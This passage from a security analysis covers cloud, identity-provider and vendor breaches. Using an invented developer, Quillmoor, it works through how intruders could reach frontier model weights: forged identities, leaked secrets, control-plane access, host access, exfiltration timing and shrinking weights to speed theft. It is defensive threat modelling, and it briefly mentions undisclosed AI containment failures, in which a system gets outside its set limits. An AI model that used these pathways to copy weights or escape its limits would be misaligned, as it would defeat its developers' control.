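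Cloudflare was among the victims. On August 17 the group copied the text of its support cases, but not the attachments, in just over three minutes. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on August 23, and Cloudflare told its own customers on September 2. It found 104 tokens for its own services in the stolen text, replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

Cloudflare could do this only for secrets it had issued itself. If a customer had pasted in an AWS key, only the customer could replace it. Cloudflare urged customers to replace anything they had ever shared through a support case. Other security companies, including Palo Alto Networks and Tanium, also acknowledged losses (Help Net Security, *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*). Zscaler lost the plain text of support cases too, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

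### Cases in 2026

The closest repeat of the Drift thefts came in June 2026 at Klue, a Canadian company that sells market intelligence. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* reported that an intruder got into the infrastructure that connects Klue to its customers' other software. From there the intruder reached customers' data in Salesforce and other sales platforms. The victims again included leading security companies, which suggests that even customers who understand the risk find it hard to limit what data a small supplier's connection can access.

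Other intruders targeted support records directly. From February 4 to 7, 2026, someone took support tickets from the telehealth company Hims & Hers through an outside customer service platform, according to the company's letter, quoted by Fixed Intel. The thefts continued for two days after the company noticed suspicious activity on February 5. A breach through a contractor's support environment exposed data on 38 million customers of the retailer ManoMano, according to CX Today's *Zendesk-Linked Contractor Breach Exposes Data of 38MN ManoMano Customers*. Zendesk, whose software the contractor used, blamed stolen credentials and said its own platform was not compromised.

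Attackers stole data from the customer records of Genesys, which sells call-centre software, but left its main products untouched, Arghire (2026) reported in October in *Genesys Hack Exposes Customer Data From Internal Systems*. In June, someone apparently used a flaw in ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to run their help desks, to access customers' data. ServiceNow disclosed little about how it happened, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*.

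Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, had to revise its account much further than Okta did. In October 2026 it confirmed that an intruder in its internal tools had exposed customers' names, email addresses and user IDs, but not credentials or session tokens (The Hacker News: *Chainalysis Confirms Intrusion Into Internal Tools and Exposure of Customer Identity Data*, 2026). The next month it disclosed that the attack had exposed all its users' password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords) and live tokens, and it shut down some services (The Hacker News: *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services*, 2026). A customer that waited for proof before replacing its tokens would have left them usable in the meantime.

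### Vendor incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that an attacker had exported data about its users from Mixpanel, a vendor that measured how people used the website for OpenAI's API. Mixpanel discovered the export on November 9, 2025, and gave OpenAI a copy of the affected records on November 25. OpenAI announced the incident the next day.

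The records could include a user's name, email address, rough location, browser, operating system, referring websites and OpenAI user or organisation ID. Chats, prompts, passwords, API keys, session tokens and payment details were not exposed. OpenAI could check the stolen data directly, so its list is more reliable than one based on incomplete logs.

In December OpenAI clarified that the incident also affected some ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the API website. It had already notified these users. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its vendors. The stolen data could help a phisher write a convincing message to OpenAI's customers, but it would not give an attacker access to their accounts or help one reach OpenAI's models.

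Two incidents in 2026 involved more sensitive material, and both began with outside software that OpenAI's developers used. After an attack on packages from TanStack, a set of free components for building websites, OpenAI reported that its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps were affected. After another component, axios, was compromised, OpenAI found that an automated process for signing its Mac apps had been exposed, and it replaced the keys involved.

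These keys prove that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief could use them to pass off malicious software as a ChatGPT app. Unlike the key stolen from Microsoft, they cannot be used to forge a sign-in. OpenAI found no evidence of misuse in either case and said passwords and API keys were unaffected.

### Keeping secrets out of support systems

Removing session tokens from a HAR file before sending it would have protected the customers whose sessions the Okta intruder took over. Okta has updated its instructions for doing this, but the precaution relies on customers who are busy with another problem and may not recognise a token. Vendors could strip tokens automatically as files arrive, although an engineer investigating a sign-in fault may need what the filter removes. Signing out after making the recording also helps, because it usually cancels the token.

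Tying a session to a device or network makes a copied token much less useful. After the intrusion, Okta released a feature that makes administrators sign in again if their network changes, but customers had to turn it on. It later extended the option to its other products and let customers restrict the addresses from which programs can connect. In 2026 Okta listed sign-in tied to a device as generally available for Mac and Windows. Network checks do little against an intruder who is already on the company's network. These rules also have to cover every route into the service. The intruder at BeyondTrust got around a device rule by using the programming interface.

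Some secrets have to reach a support engineer. A developer can send them through a one-time channel, such as a link that shows the secret once and then deletes it. If an intruder opens the link first, the engineer finds it empty and can raise the alarm. A temporary account with few permissions, deleted when the case closes, is safer still. It is hard to get people to do either. Simply not asking for secrets is not enough, as Cloudflare's 104 tokens show.

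Replacing secrets after a theft works only if the company knows which secrets it has. An inventory should record what each secret opens, who is responsible for it and which vendors have seen it. Cloudflare's mistake also suggests a simpler rule of canceling any secret that seems unused. Canceling an unused secret breaks nothing, and if something does break, the company has found a secret missing from its inventory. After the Drift thefts, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its connected outside services every week, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen secret if the theft goes unnoticed.

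Deleting old tickets reduces what an intruder can take. Okta changed how long its support system keeps data, and Cloudflare deleted the HAR files on its own wiki. Deletion would have helped most in the Drift thefts, where the group copied whole collections of cases, but it would not have helped BeyondTrust, whose file was less than 30 minutes old. A developer usually cannot control how long a vendor keeps tickets, but it can search its own past cases for secrets and replace any it finds.

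## How far a provider intrusion could reach towards model weights

The intruders in the cases so far took email, source code, support files and working passwords. None of their publicly known victims has reported losing a frontier model's weights. How close the intruders could have come depends on where they started and how many barriers lay between that point and the weights.

Quillmoor, an invented AI developer, keeps its newest model's 2 terabytes of weights in storage rented from a large cloud provider. Its staff sign in through the same provider's identity service. Few people can open the weight storage, and the research machines can send data only to approved addresses.

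### The chain that protects stored weights

Copying Quillmoor's weights out of storage requires permission to read the storage, permission to use the decryption key, and a network path for moving the data out.

The storage service enforces the read permission by checking the caller's token and looking up the caller's role on each request. Quillmoor has given the reading role to four researchers and one training program.

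Encryption adds a barrier beyond access permissions only if the customer sets it up that way. By default, the large clouds encrypt what they store and manage the keys themselves, and the storage service decrypts files for anyone allowed to read them. This protects against a stolen disk but not against an intruder posing as one of the four researchers.

Quillmoor has instead created its own key in the provider's key management service, and the provider checks that each reader has permission to use it. Clouds differ in whether they do this. On AWS, a person who opens a file needs permission to use the key as well as to read the file. On Azure, the storage service usually holds the key permission itself, so the customer can use the key to cut off all access at once but not to control access for each reader.

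The weight storage accepts only private connections from Quillmoor's research environment. Machines in that environment can send data out only slowly and only to approved addresses.

Quillmoor chooses the settings for all of this, but the provider runs the software that applies them, and its identity service confirms the identity of everyone the checks let through. The exception would be a key that Quillmoor held outside the provider's systems.

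### Starting from a forged staff identity

An intruder who can pose as a Quillmoor employee can immediately read whatever that employee can, usually email, shared documents and some code. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who tricked employees during sign-in and then used their accounts to open email, SharePoint and OneDrive files.

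Microsoft (2026) traced one such attack, by a group it calls Storm-2949, much further. The group persuaded several employees of one organisation, including IT staff and senior leaders, to approve password resets. It used genuine accounts and did not breach Microsoft's own systems, but an intruder with forged tokens for the same people would have had much the same access.

Storm-2949 targeted files first. It downloaded thousands from one account in a single action and repeated this with every account it took over, probably because each person could open different folders. It was especially interested in documents about remote access to the organisation's network. At an AI developer, the same search might turn up training plans and documents describing where the weights are stored.

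Most of Quillmoor's staff do not have the role needed to read the weights, so forging an ordinary employee's identity would not open the storage. An intruder who can forge any identity would instead impersonate one of the four researchers who have that role, which would satisfy both the read check and the key check. The last barrier would be the network path, since the intruder would have to work from a machine inside the research environment, but the same forged identity might also give access to one.

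OpenAI requires several people to approve access to its weights. This is a strong defence against a dishonest employee or a single stolen account, but a weaker one against a thief with the identity provider's signing key, who could pose as the person asking and then as each approver. The defence would still work if approvers had to confirm with something the identity provider does not control, such as a hardware key registered in a separate system. A real approver might also notice an approval they never gave.

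### Starting from a leaked secret

A leaked secret gives an attacker the same permissions as its owner. The one stolen from the Department of Veterans Affairs gave access to a test environment. The most dangerous secret at Quillmoor belongs to the training program, which must be able to save weights and read them back if a run crashes. The program cannot wait for people to approve each request, so its secret carries both read permission and key permission. An attacker who stole it would only need a network path to the weights and would have to use the secret before it expired.

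An attacker can use a less powerful secret to obtain a more powerful one. Storm-2949 repeatedly failed to get into the organisation's main production application, probably because of network restrictions. It then found that one of its stolen accounts had full control over a store of secrets, and it took dozens of them in four minutes. Microsoft believes these included the application's credentials.

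Secrets can also let an intruder move from one company to another. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, traced what happened after someone misused internal credentials in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. Uber said an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data in cloud storage that Uber had set up for the vendor, and that Uber's own alerts never went off. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to storage holding records of its coding agents' work. Those records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered version of the Claude Code extension that Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours on October 29. The public statements do not confirm that a single intrusion caused all of this.

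Hosting companies have leaked their customers' secrets as well.

- Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reported 16 days of unauthorised activity at Brev, Nvidia's service for renting AI machines. The keys let customers log in to their machines. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had misused them.
- Acquia, which hosts websites, told customers to replace their security keys after an attack on its cloud tools, according to DysruptionHub's *Acquia tells customers to replace security keys after cyberattack* (2026).
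- Railway, another hosting company, lost users' API keys in November 2026, according to a list of recent breaches by Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*.

A login key for a training machine matters more to an AI developer than most secrets, because the machine is already inside the research environment. The storage that holds the weights would accept a connection from the machine, and any program running on the machine might have permission to read them.

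Narrow permissions do stop intruders, though. Storm-2949 took over one of the organisation's virtual machines and tried to use the machine's own identity to read the store of secrets, but the machine had never been given that permission. The group also tried to add a new credential to a program's account, which would have let it stay inside after the organisation reset its passwords. That attempt failed for the same reason.

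### Starting from the control plane

An intruder in the control plane might be using a Quillmoor administrator's account or be inside the provider's own management systems. The effects on the weights are similar, but Quillmoor is much more likely to notice an intruder using its administrator's account.

Either intruder could immediately see an inventory of everything Quillmoor rents, including the names and sizes of its storage areas, who can open them, and the network rules around them. A 2-terabyte collection that only four people can read would not be hard to pick out. Reading the weights requires another permission, but an intruder with enough authority in the control plane can grant it to themselves.

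An intruder with the right management permissions can also change network restrictions. Storm-2949 used stolen permissions to change the storage's network rules and allow connections from its own addresses. It then collected the storage's access keys and downloaded large amounts of data over several days. It opened a database in a similar way and deleted the altered rules afterwards. Quillmoor's private connection would also have failed to stop someone with the authority to change it.

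Quillmoor could still detect an intruder posing as an administrator, because the control plane logs changes to permissions and network rules. An alert on any change to the weight storage could reach someone before the intruder finished copying the weights. Quillmoor could also assign permission to change storage settings and permission to use the key to different people, so that one stolen account would not be enough.

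An intruder inside the provider might not need a Quillmoor account, and might leave no trace in the records Quillmoor can see. No intruder is publicly known to have used a major cloud's control plane this way. The closest thing to proof that this is possible is the actor token flaw that Dirk-jan Mollema found in 2025, which could have given an outsider rights over almost any Entra ID customer's Azure subscriptions.

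### Starting from the host or its operator

An intruder who controls the host may be able to read the weights from memory while the model runs. None of the three links would prevent this, because the program that loaded the weights has already passed the read check and the key check, and the data is already on a machine the intruder controls.

One machine may hold only part of a model, which limits what an intruder can steal from it. If Quillmoor divides its weights evenly among eight machines, each holds 250 gigabytes, and a thief who controls one gets an eighth of the model, which does not run. The data centre's operator, or someone using an operator's account, could reach all eight. Confidential computing is then the main remaining barrier, if the developer uses it.

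The nearest public case is again Fireworks. On October 23, 2026, an intruder breached a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. The next day, the intruder used the provider "to reach Fireworks development machines" and ran an unauthorised program there, according to the company's explanation, quoted by Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

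Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and its host may not resemble the large clouds, but frontier developers also rent from smaller cloud companies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the AI hardware business, argued in August 2026 that most of the newer clouds specialising in AI have poor security.

### How long it takes to copy 2 terabytes

Weights are large, so a developer can slow a thief by limiting how fast data leaves its research environment. Copying Quillmoor's 2 terabytes takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second, 2.3 days at 10 megabytes a second, and 23 days at 1 megabyte a second.

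A limit is only useful if somebody notices the theft before it finishes. Past intrusions give a rough idea of how long that takes.

| Intrusion | How long the intruder had | Share of 2 terabytes that would fit through at 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 in Exchange Online | At least 31 days before the State Department noticed | All, with about a week to spare |
| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft | About seven weeks before Microsoft noticed | All, twice over |
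| Okta's support system | 19 days before Okta disabled the account | About 80% |
| Nvidia's Brev | 16 days of activity | About 70% |

With transfers limited to 10 megabytes a second, all of these intruders would have had time to copy the weights. The two groups that broke into Microsoft's systems would have had time even under the slowest limit.

The comparison is a little unfair to Quillmoor, because those intruders were mostly reading email, which looks like ordinary work. Copying the weights out would fill Quillmoor's connection for 23 days, and an alarm on the total amount of data leaving would catch it within a day or two. But a thief who can process the weights before sending them could shrink them by storing each number less precisely. Halving the size would cut the transfer to about 12 days, with some loss of model quality.

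All this assumes that the data leaves through Quillmoor's research environment. Often it would not.

| Starting point | Route the copy takes | Does Quillmoor's limit slow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged staff identity, used from inside the research environment | Out through Quillmoor's own connection | Yes |
| Leaked secret that works only from inside the environment | Out through Quillmoor's own connection | Yes |
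| Forged identity or leaked secret that the storage accepts from anywhere | Straight from the storage to the thief | No |
| Control plane | From the storage to another account, or to an address the intruder has allowed | No |
| Host or its operator | From the machine, over a network the operator controls | No |

Quillmoor's limit applies to traffic from its own machines, so it would not restrict an intruder who copied the weights from the provider's side. Copying inside a data centre could also be much faster. At 10 gigabits a second, 2 terabytes takes about 27 minutes.

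The thief would still have to get the data out of the provider, but they could first copy it to an account they had rented themselves and then download it like any other customer. Two terabytes is an ordinary amount for a large cloud to send in a day. The provider might have its own limits and alarms on internal copying, and a good one probably does, but Quillmoor can't set or test them.

### When one company's sign-in opens another company's cloud

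Now suppose Quillmoor rents more chips from a second cloud and sets up single sign-on so that its staff don't need another password. An administrator configures the second cloud to trust the first provider's identity service and lists which groups of staff get which roles. When an employee opens the second cloud's management page, it sends them to the first provider to sign in, and they return with a token that the second cloud accepts.

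Programs can do the same through linked workload identities, which OpenAI already offers to customers whose programs run on Azure. Quillmoor's training program would present the second cloud with a token issued by the first and get a short-lived credential in return.

This removes a common weakness, since there is no long-lasting key to leak. If Cursor had linked its storage to Fireworks' programs in this way, an intruder could still have requested passes while controlling one of those programs, but their access would have ended soon after Fireworks shut them out.

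The drawback is that the second cloud is now only as safe as the first company's sign-in. A thief who could forge tokens for Quillmoor's staff could enter the second cloud as an administrator even if nothing there was faulty, because the second cloud, like any outside service, could not detect the forgery. An intruder who started in the second cloud could not use the same route into the first, because the first does not trust the second's sign-in.

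Some companies set their Microsoft sign-in page to redirect users to another identity provider, such as Okta, which checks them and reports back. This can help against phishing. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes a phishing kit that made no attempt to handle such a redirect, and Okta had not seen Microsoft accounts compromised directly. The arrangement would not help against a forged Entra ID token, because Entra ID still issues the final token and the forger bypasses both sign-in pages. A company that uses it is therefore exposed to a compromise of either provider.

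How much a link exposes depends on what it allows. Quillmoor could let one named program read one storage area and nothing else, and a forged token for that program would have the same limits. The second cloud could also require its own extra check for administrators. But companies often set up single sign-on so that a group of administrators in one system gets full control of the other, which is convenient but gives the same control to anyone posing as one of those administrators.

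A shared identity service weakens the protection a developer gets from using several clouds. Anthropic's weights, for example, are held on machines owned by several competing companies. A break-in at one would not by itself give access to storage at another, unless the same identity service authenticates the administrators of both.

### What intruders have actually taken

No public case shows anyone stealing a frontier model's weights through a cloud or identity provider. The closest is the Fireworks breach of early October 2026, in which the intruder used Fireworks' own credentials. Fireworks found that, for a limited set of accounts, the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and "incomplete models". Press reports sometimes confuse this breach with a later one that month at the company that hosted Fireworks' machines, but the intruder reached the models in the first breach.

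That still matters, because Fireworks is a provider to the businesses whose accounts were affected, and they may have lost parts of their models through a company they trusted to run them. Fireworks mainly offers openly published models, so these were most likely customers' adapted versions. "Incomplete" could mean either partly copied files or models that were still in training.

Other thefts have come near a developer's research without reaching its weights. In early 2023, an intruder got into an online forum for OpenAI's staff and took details about the design of the company's technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI apparently lost no training data, algorithms or results. Hugging Face, which hosts published models, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that intruders had accessed internal datasets and credentials.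 The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models.

Intruders have usually taken email, source code and secrets, partly because that is what they wanted. Storm-0558 was after diplomats' correspondence, and Midnight Blizzard began by looking for information about itself. Such data is also easy to take. One stolen or forged identity is often enough to read someone's mail, and an intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes.

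Criminals have another reason to prefer secrets to weights: running a frontier model takes many expensive processors, whereas a stolen key gives immediate use of a model on someone else's account. Greig reports that Google's incident responders have seen this kind of theft lead to more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. Tom's Hardware reported that outsiders also gained access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, without needing its weights, by using information from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems.

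Governments have different interests from criminals. Unlike a stolen key, which its owner can cancel, stolen weights keep working and can be studied or retrained in private. A state also has processors to run them on. The criminal cases therefore provide little evidence about the theft that would matter most, a state stealing weights.

The absence of a public case is also weak evidence that none has happened. A copy made on the provider's side might leave no trace the developer could find, and a developer that found one might not disclose it. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion, but the public learned of it from press reports the following year. KQED makes a similar point about containment failures, in which an AI system gets outside the limits set for it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed any, and no rule in force requires the others to do so.

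### Whether the barriers would hold

The reassuring argument is that an intruder at a provider would have to find the weights, get permission to read them, get use of the key and move terabytes unnoticed. Intruders have often been stopped well before that. Storm-0558 held one of the most powerful keys known to have been stolen, but as far as Microsoft could tell, it used the key only to access mailboxes. Cloudflare's intruder had administrative access to one internal system but did not reach Cloudflare's network. Storm-2949 was refused several times inside a single customer's tenant, even though that customer had given some of its staff far too much access.

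This is convincing for an intruder who starts with an ordinary employee's identity or a stray password. It is much less convincing for one who starts in the control plane, because the barriers there are not independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of the three links that protect Quillmoor's storage. The chance of getting past all three would be one in a thousand if the links were independent, but one in ten if a single forged administrator's identity could change all of them.

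The flaw Mollema found offered exactly that kind of identity, which suggests that the second case is plausible. Nobody has shown publicly that such an identity could be used to reach a frontier developer's weights, and extra approvals or alarms might well have stopped an intruder who had one. But the developers could not have known in advance that they needed these protections against their own identity provider.

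Intrusions into a cloud provider's control plane or hosts are rare, and the two groups known to have broken into Microsoft's systems do not seem to have got that far. An AI developer can therefore be fairly confident that another mailbox theft will not lead to the theft of its model weights. It can be less confident if an intruder reaches the control plane or hosts, where its own security settings offer little protection. Moving one of the three links out of the provider's hands would reduce this risk more than tightening all three. If Quillmoor kept the encryption key itself, an intruder at the provider could steal only 2 terabytes of unreadable data, at least until Quillmoor loaded the weights to run the model.

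## What changes when many developers share the same few providers

An intruder who reached Quillmoor's weights through a flaw in its cloud provider could probably use the same flaw against the provider's other customers. Security researchers call this monoculture risk, the danger that many systems will fail together because they share a weakness. The word comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out the harvest if every farmer plants the same crop.

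### The 2003 warning about Microsoft

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argues that computing has this problem. The report, by seven security experts, is about Microsoft, whose Windows operating system then had more than 90% of the US consumer market. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had long opposed Microsoft's dominance, published the report but said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. @Stake, the security company where Geer was chief technical officer, fired him for co-writing it, according to Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate*.

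Geer and colleagues argued that an attack can harm a whole society if it hits an indispensable target, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or if it spreads uncontrollably from machine to machine, which they called cascade failure. The Slammer and Nimda worms spread this way because nearly all Windows computers had the same flaws. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns but not against cascade failure, because the spares have the same flaws. Geer and colleagues recommended diversity and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

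Critics replied that diversity has costs. RedMonk (2003) pointed out that staff who had watched only for Windows flaws would have to watch for flaws in two systems. Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, debated Geer in 2004 and took the position that forcing diversity doesn't solve the problem, according to notes by cdevers (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*

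The most detailed criticism came from one of the seven authors. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still thought monocultures were dangerous but found the original analysis too simple. Computers running the same software have different settings, updates and firewalls, and the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Running two systems also takes more money and expertise, and one system secured by experts is far safer than two set up by people who know them less well. A company with two or three products has very little diversity compared with a potato crop of hundreds of varieties, and an attacker can get in through a flaw in any of the products.

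These arguments apply differently to clouds because Windows ran as millions of separate copies, whereas Entra ID is one service that Microsoft runs for everyone. Differences between customers therefore protect them much less. No customer's own settings could have blocked Storm-0558's forged tokens or attacks using the actor token flaw.

On the other hand, Geer and colleagues accepted that a society can protect a few indispensable targets by concentrating enough trained people around them. A provider's signing system is such a target. The case for or against relying on a few clouds therefore depends mostly on how well the providers guard these systems. Microsoft left a 2016 signing key on its trusted list until 2023, which is a bad sign.

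A provider can also build some diversity into a service. Birman and Schneider (2009) argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that a monoculture is a sensible defence when combined with automated diversity, in which software varies each copy slightly so that the same attack does not work on every copy. Using separate signing keys for separate groups of customers, as Microsoft does for its national clouds, has a similar effect.

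### Five developers, with and without a shared provider

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose five developers each face a 2% chance of compromise in any year. In the first case, their risks are independent. In the second, all five use the same provider, and there is a 1% chance that an intruder gets into it and compromises all of them. Each developer also has a separate 1% risk of its own.

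| Developers compromised in a year | Independent risks | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 94.1% |
| One | 9.2% | 4.8% |
| Two to four | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| All five | About 3 in a billion | 1.0% |
| Expected number of victims | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When five developers share a provider, the expected number of victims hardly changes, but the chance that all five are compromised at once becomes about three million times higher. Such an event would happen about once a century, compared with roughly once in 300 million years if their risks were independent.

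Sharing providers also has the advantage of lowering the chance that at least one developer is compromised, from 9.6% to 5.9%, because the same number of victims is concentrated in fewer years.

Whether sharing a provider is worse than using separate ones depends on what the intruder wants. A government that wants to run a frontier model gains much more from the first set of weights it steals than from the fifth. For that kind of theft, the chance that at least one developer is compromised matters most, and sharing a provider looks better. An intruder who wants to know what every developer is planning, or to disrupt all of them in the same week, gains much more when they share a provider.

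The advantage disappears if sharing attracts enough extra attacks. In this example, if the provider's yearly risk rose from 1% to about 5%, the chance that at least one developer is compromised would be as high as with independent risks. A fivefold rise is quite possible, since an intelligence service would presumably work much harder to reach five developers than one.

The example also assumes that an intruder who gets into the provider compromises every developer there. Real intruders have been more selective. Storm-0558 could have opened almost any Exchange Online mailbox but read the mail of 22 organisations. The 1% is therefore better understood as the chance that all five developers are exposed.

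### The cost of using several clouds

A developer that keeps copies of its weights with three providers to reduce its dependence on any one of them can increase the risk that the weights are exposed. If each provider has an independent 2% chance of a break-in that exposes the weights, the chance that at least one copy is exposed is 5.9%, nearly three times the risk with a single provider.

The same arrangement works very well against breakdowns. If each provider had a 2% chance of being offline on a given day and their faults were unrelated, all three would be offline together on only about eight days in a million.

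If all five developers kept copies of their weights at the same three providers, a break-in at any one of the three could expose every developer's weights. The chance of that would be 5.9% a year, compared with 2% if they all used one provider. Some developers have already moved partway toward this arrangement, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude. These figures assume that an intruder at a provider could read any weights stored there.

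Schneier's objection about small numbers of products applies to cloud providers. Geer and colleagues wanted different organisations to use different systems, so that one attack could not reach them all. Five developers that each rent from the same three clouds lack that diversity, even if each describes itself as diversified.

Splitting storage and key-holding between two providers can protect the weights better than having both do the same job. When one provider stores the encrypted weights and another, unconnected company holds the key, a thief would have to break into both. If each has a 2% chance of being breached in a given year, the chance of both being breached that year is 0.04%, or about once in 2,500 years. This works only for stored weights, and only if the same sign-in service doesn't control both accounts.

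### What the outages of 2025 and 2026 revealed

Outages are the clearest public evidence of which services depend on the same suppliers, because customers notice them within minutes, while thefts often stay secret.

| Date | Provider | What failed | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | Google Cloud | A system that checks customers' requests crashed worldwide | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Replit and Character's chatbots |
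| October 19–20, 2025 | AWS | A database service in Northern Virginia became unreachable | Amazon's account names none |
| October 29–30, 2025 | Microsoft Azure | Azure Front Door, which handles web traffic, had delays and errors | Microsoft's Copilot for Security |
| November 18, 2025 | Cloudflare | A file used to detect bots doubled in size | ChatGPT, Sora and Claude |
| August 20, 2026 | Google Cloud | Many services in Oregon slowed down or failed | Unknown |
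| October 20, 2026 | Google Cloud | A data centre serving the London region lost power | Unknown |

The June 2025 Google Cloud outage had the widest recorded effect on AI companies. VentureBeat reported problems with ChatGPT and Claude, and SiliconANGLE (2025) listed Anthropic, Replit and Character Technologies among the affected companies. Google had added the faulty code on May 29, according to its incident report, reposted by Ventrata (2025). It released the code region by region to catch errors early. But the fault stayed hidden until a policy change triggered it, and Google's system copied that change around the world within seconds, according to the passage Willison (2025) quoted.

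The fault also spread through other suppliers. Cloudflare's storage service relied partly on an outside cloud provider, according to Hartman and Desai (2025) in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*. A Cloudflare spokesperson identified the provider as Google. When the storage failed, Cloudflare's product for controlling access to companies' internal applications rejected every login that required an identity check, and all requests to the AI models that Cloudflare hosted failed. The outage lasted almost two and a half hours.

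OpenAI said that day that problems at "multiple external internet providers" had affected its single sign-on and other login methods, according to The National (2025). OpenAI did not name the providers, so the problems may have reached it through Google, Cloudflare or both.

The AWS outage in October lasted more than 14 hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two copies of an automated program interfered with each other and deleted the network addresses of a database service that many other Amazon services use. Machines that were already running kept running, so a training run in progress could have continued if it did not need the affected services. But customers could not reliably start new machines, and for about an hour and a half some could not sign in, including those who used an outside identity provider to manage machines in other regions.

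Nine days after the AWS outage ended, a failure at Microsoft affected parts of Entra ID, including some identity and access management functions, according to the notice reposted in Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage* (2025). The failure lasted a little over eight hours, and CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* (2025) describes it as less disruptive than the AWS outage.

Cloudflare's November 2025 outage took ChatGPT and Sora, OpenAI's video app, offline, and Anthropic's Claude reportedly had problems too. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) reported that the outage lasted about five and a half hours and that Cloudflare handles traffic for about 20% of the world's websites. Although Anthropic had spread its computing across several clouds, it relied on the same company as its competitor OpenAI to connect users to its products.

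Google Cloud (2026) reported that the 2026 incident in Oregon also affected its identity and access management service, and that the one in London began with an outside power failure.

These cases show that companies do not always know what they depend on. Cloudflare designed its storage service to have no single point of failure, but the service still relied on one central store of data. A developer that rents from two providers may likewise discover that one relies on the other, which means the two providers' risks are not independent.

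### Why an outage says little about theft

Outages show that developers depend on the same suppliers, but not that those suppliers hold anything worth stealing. For example, a developer's website goes offline when the company that carries its traffic fails, even if that company has never held a copy of the model's weights.

Some outages happen because security controls work as intended. Cloudflare designed its access product to "fail closed", so it refuses entry when it cannot check who someone is. In June 2025 this locked out legitimate staff, but it would also have locked out an intruder with a stolen password. When a thief uses forged tokens, the checks appear to work normally but let the thief in.

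An accidental outage affects whoever is using the faulty system, while a thief chooses targets and tries not to disrupt anything. The number of companies an outage hits is therefore a poor guide to how many a thief would steal from. It may be a better guide to how many a thief could reach, but only if the outage involves a service that controls access, such as sign-in.

Outages can weaken security indirectly. During the June outage, Cloudflare switched off some checks in Turnstile, its tool for telling people from bots, so that visitors could still get through. While the checks were off, someone could have reused a pass meant to work only once. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask, including who had approved emergency changes and whether staff had moved work to personal devices. A developer that loosens its rules to keep working during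 an outage may forget to restore them.

### How concentrated the cloud market is

Three companies received 61% of the $168 billion spent worldwide on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
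| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

SpaceX had 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce had 2% each.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market above 2,500 counts as very concentrated. The cloud market scores about 1,350 based on Synergy's figures, and the top three providers' combined share has fallen slightly over the past year.

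That score probably understates the shared risk. Anthropic counts as a separate cloud company, but it runs its services largely on machines it rents from the others. The index also measures revenue rather than access, so it doesn't show how many customers one stolen signing key would expose.

### Whether large providers are safer

*On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) takes a more balanced view than the 2003 report, on which Geer was the lead author. It accepts that large companies often defend themselves better, partly because they can hire specialists and partly because they see attacks on many customers at once. But attackers also concentrate on the largest targets. The paper cites a model in which malware writers ignore Macs until Apple has at least a sixth of the market.

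A large provider may stop a larger share of attacks than a small company but also attract more of them. In one example, the provider stops 99.9% of attacks and the company stops 75%. If each faces one attack, the company is much safer moving its systems to the provider. But a provider that faces 287 attacks has only about a 75% chance of stopping them all, so if it attracts more than 287 attacks for each one on the company, the company is safer on its own.

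A frontier developer would attract serious attacks wherever it kept its machines, which strengthens the case for moving to a cloud provider. If it faced 20 attacks a year on its own, moving would be safer until the provider faced about 5,750. The young companies that train frontier models have grown very quickly, and some would struggle to match the security staff of Amazon or Google.

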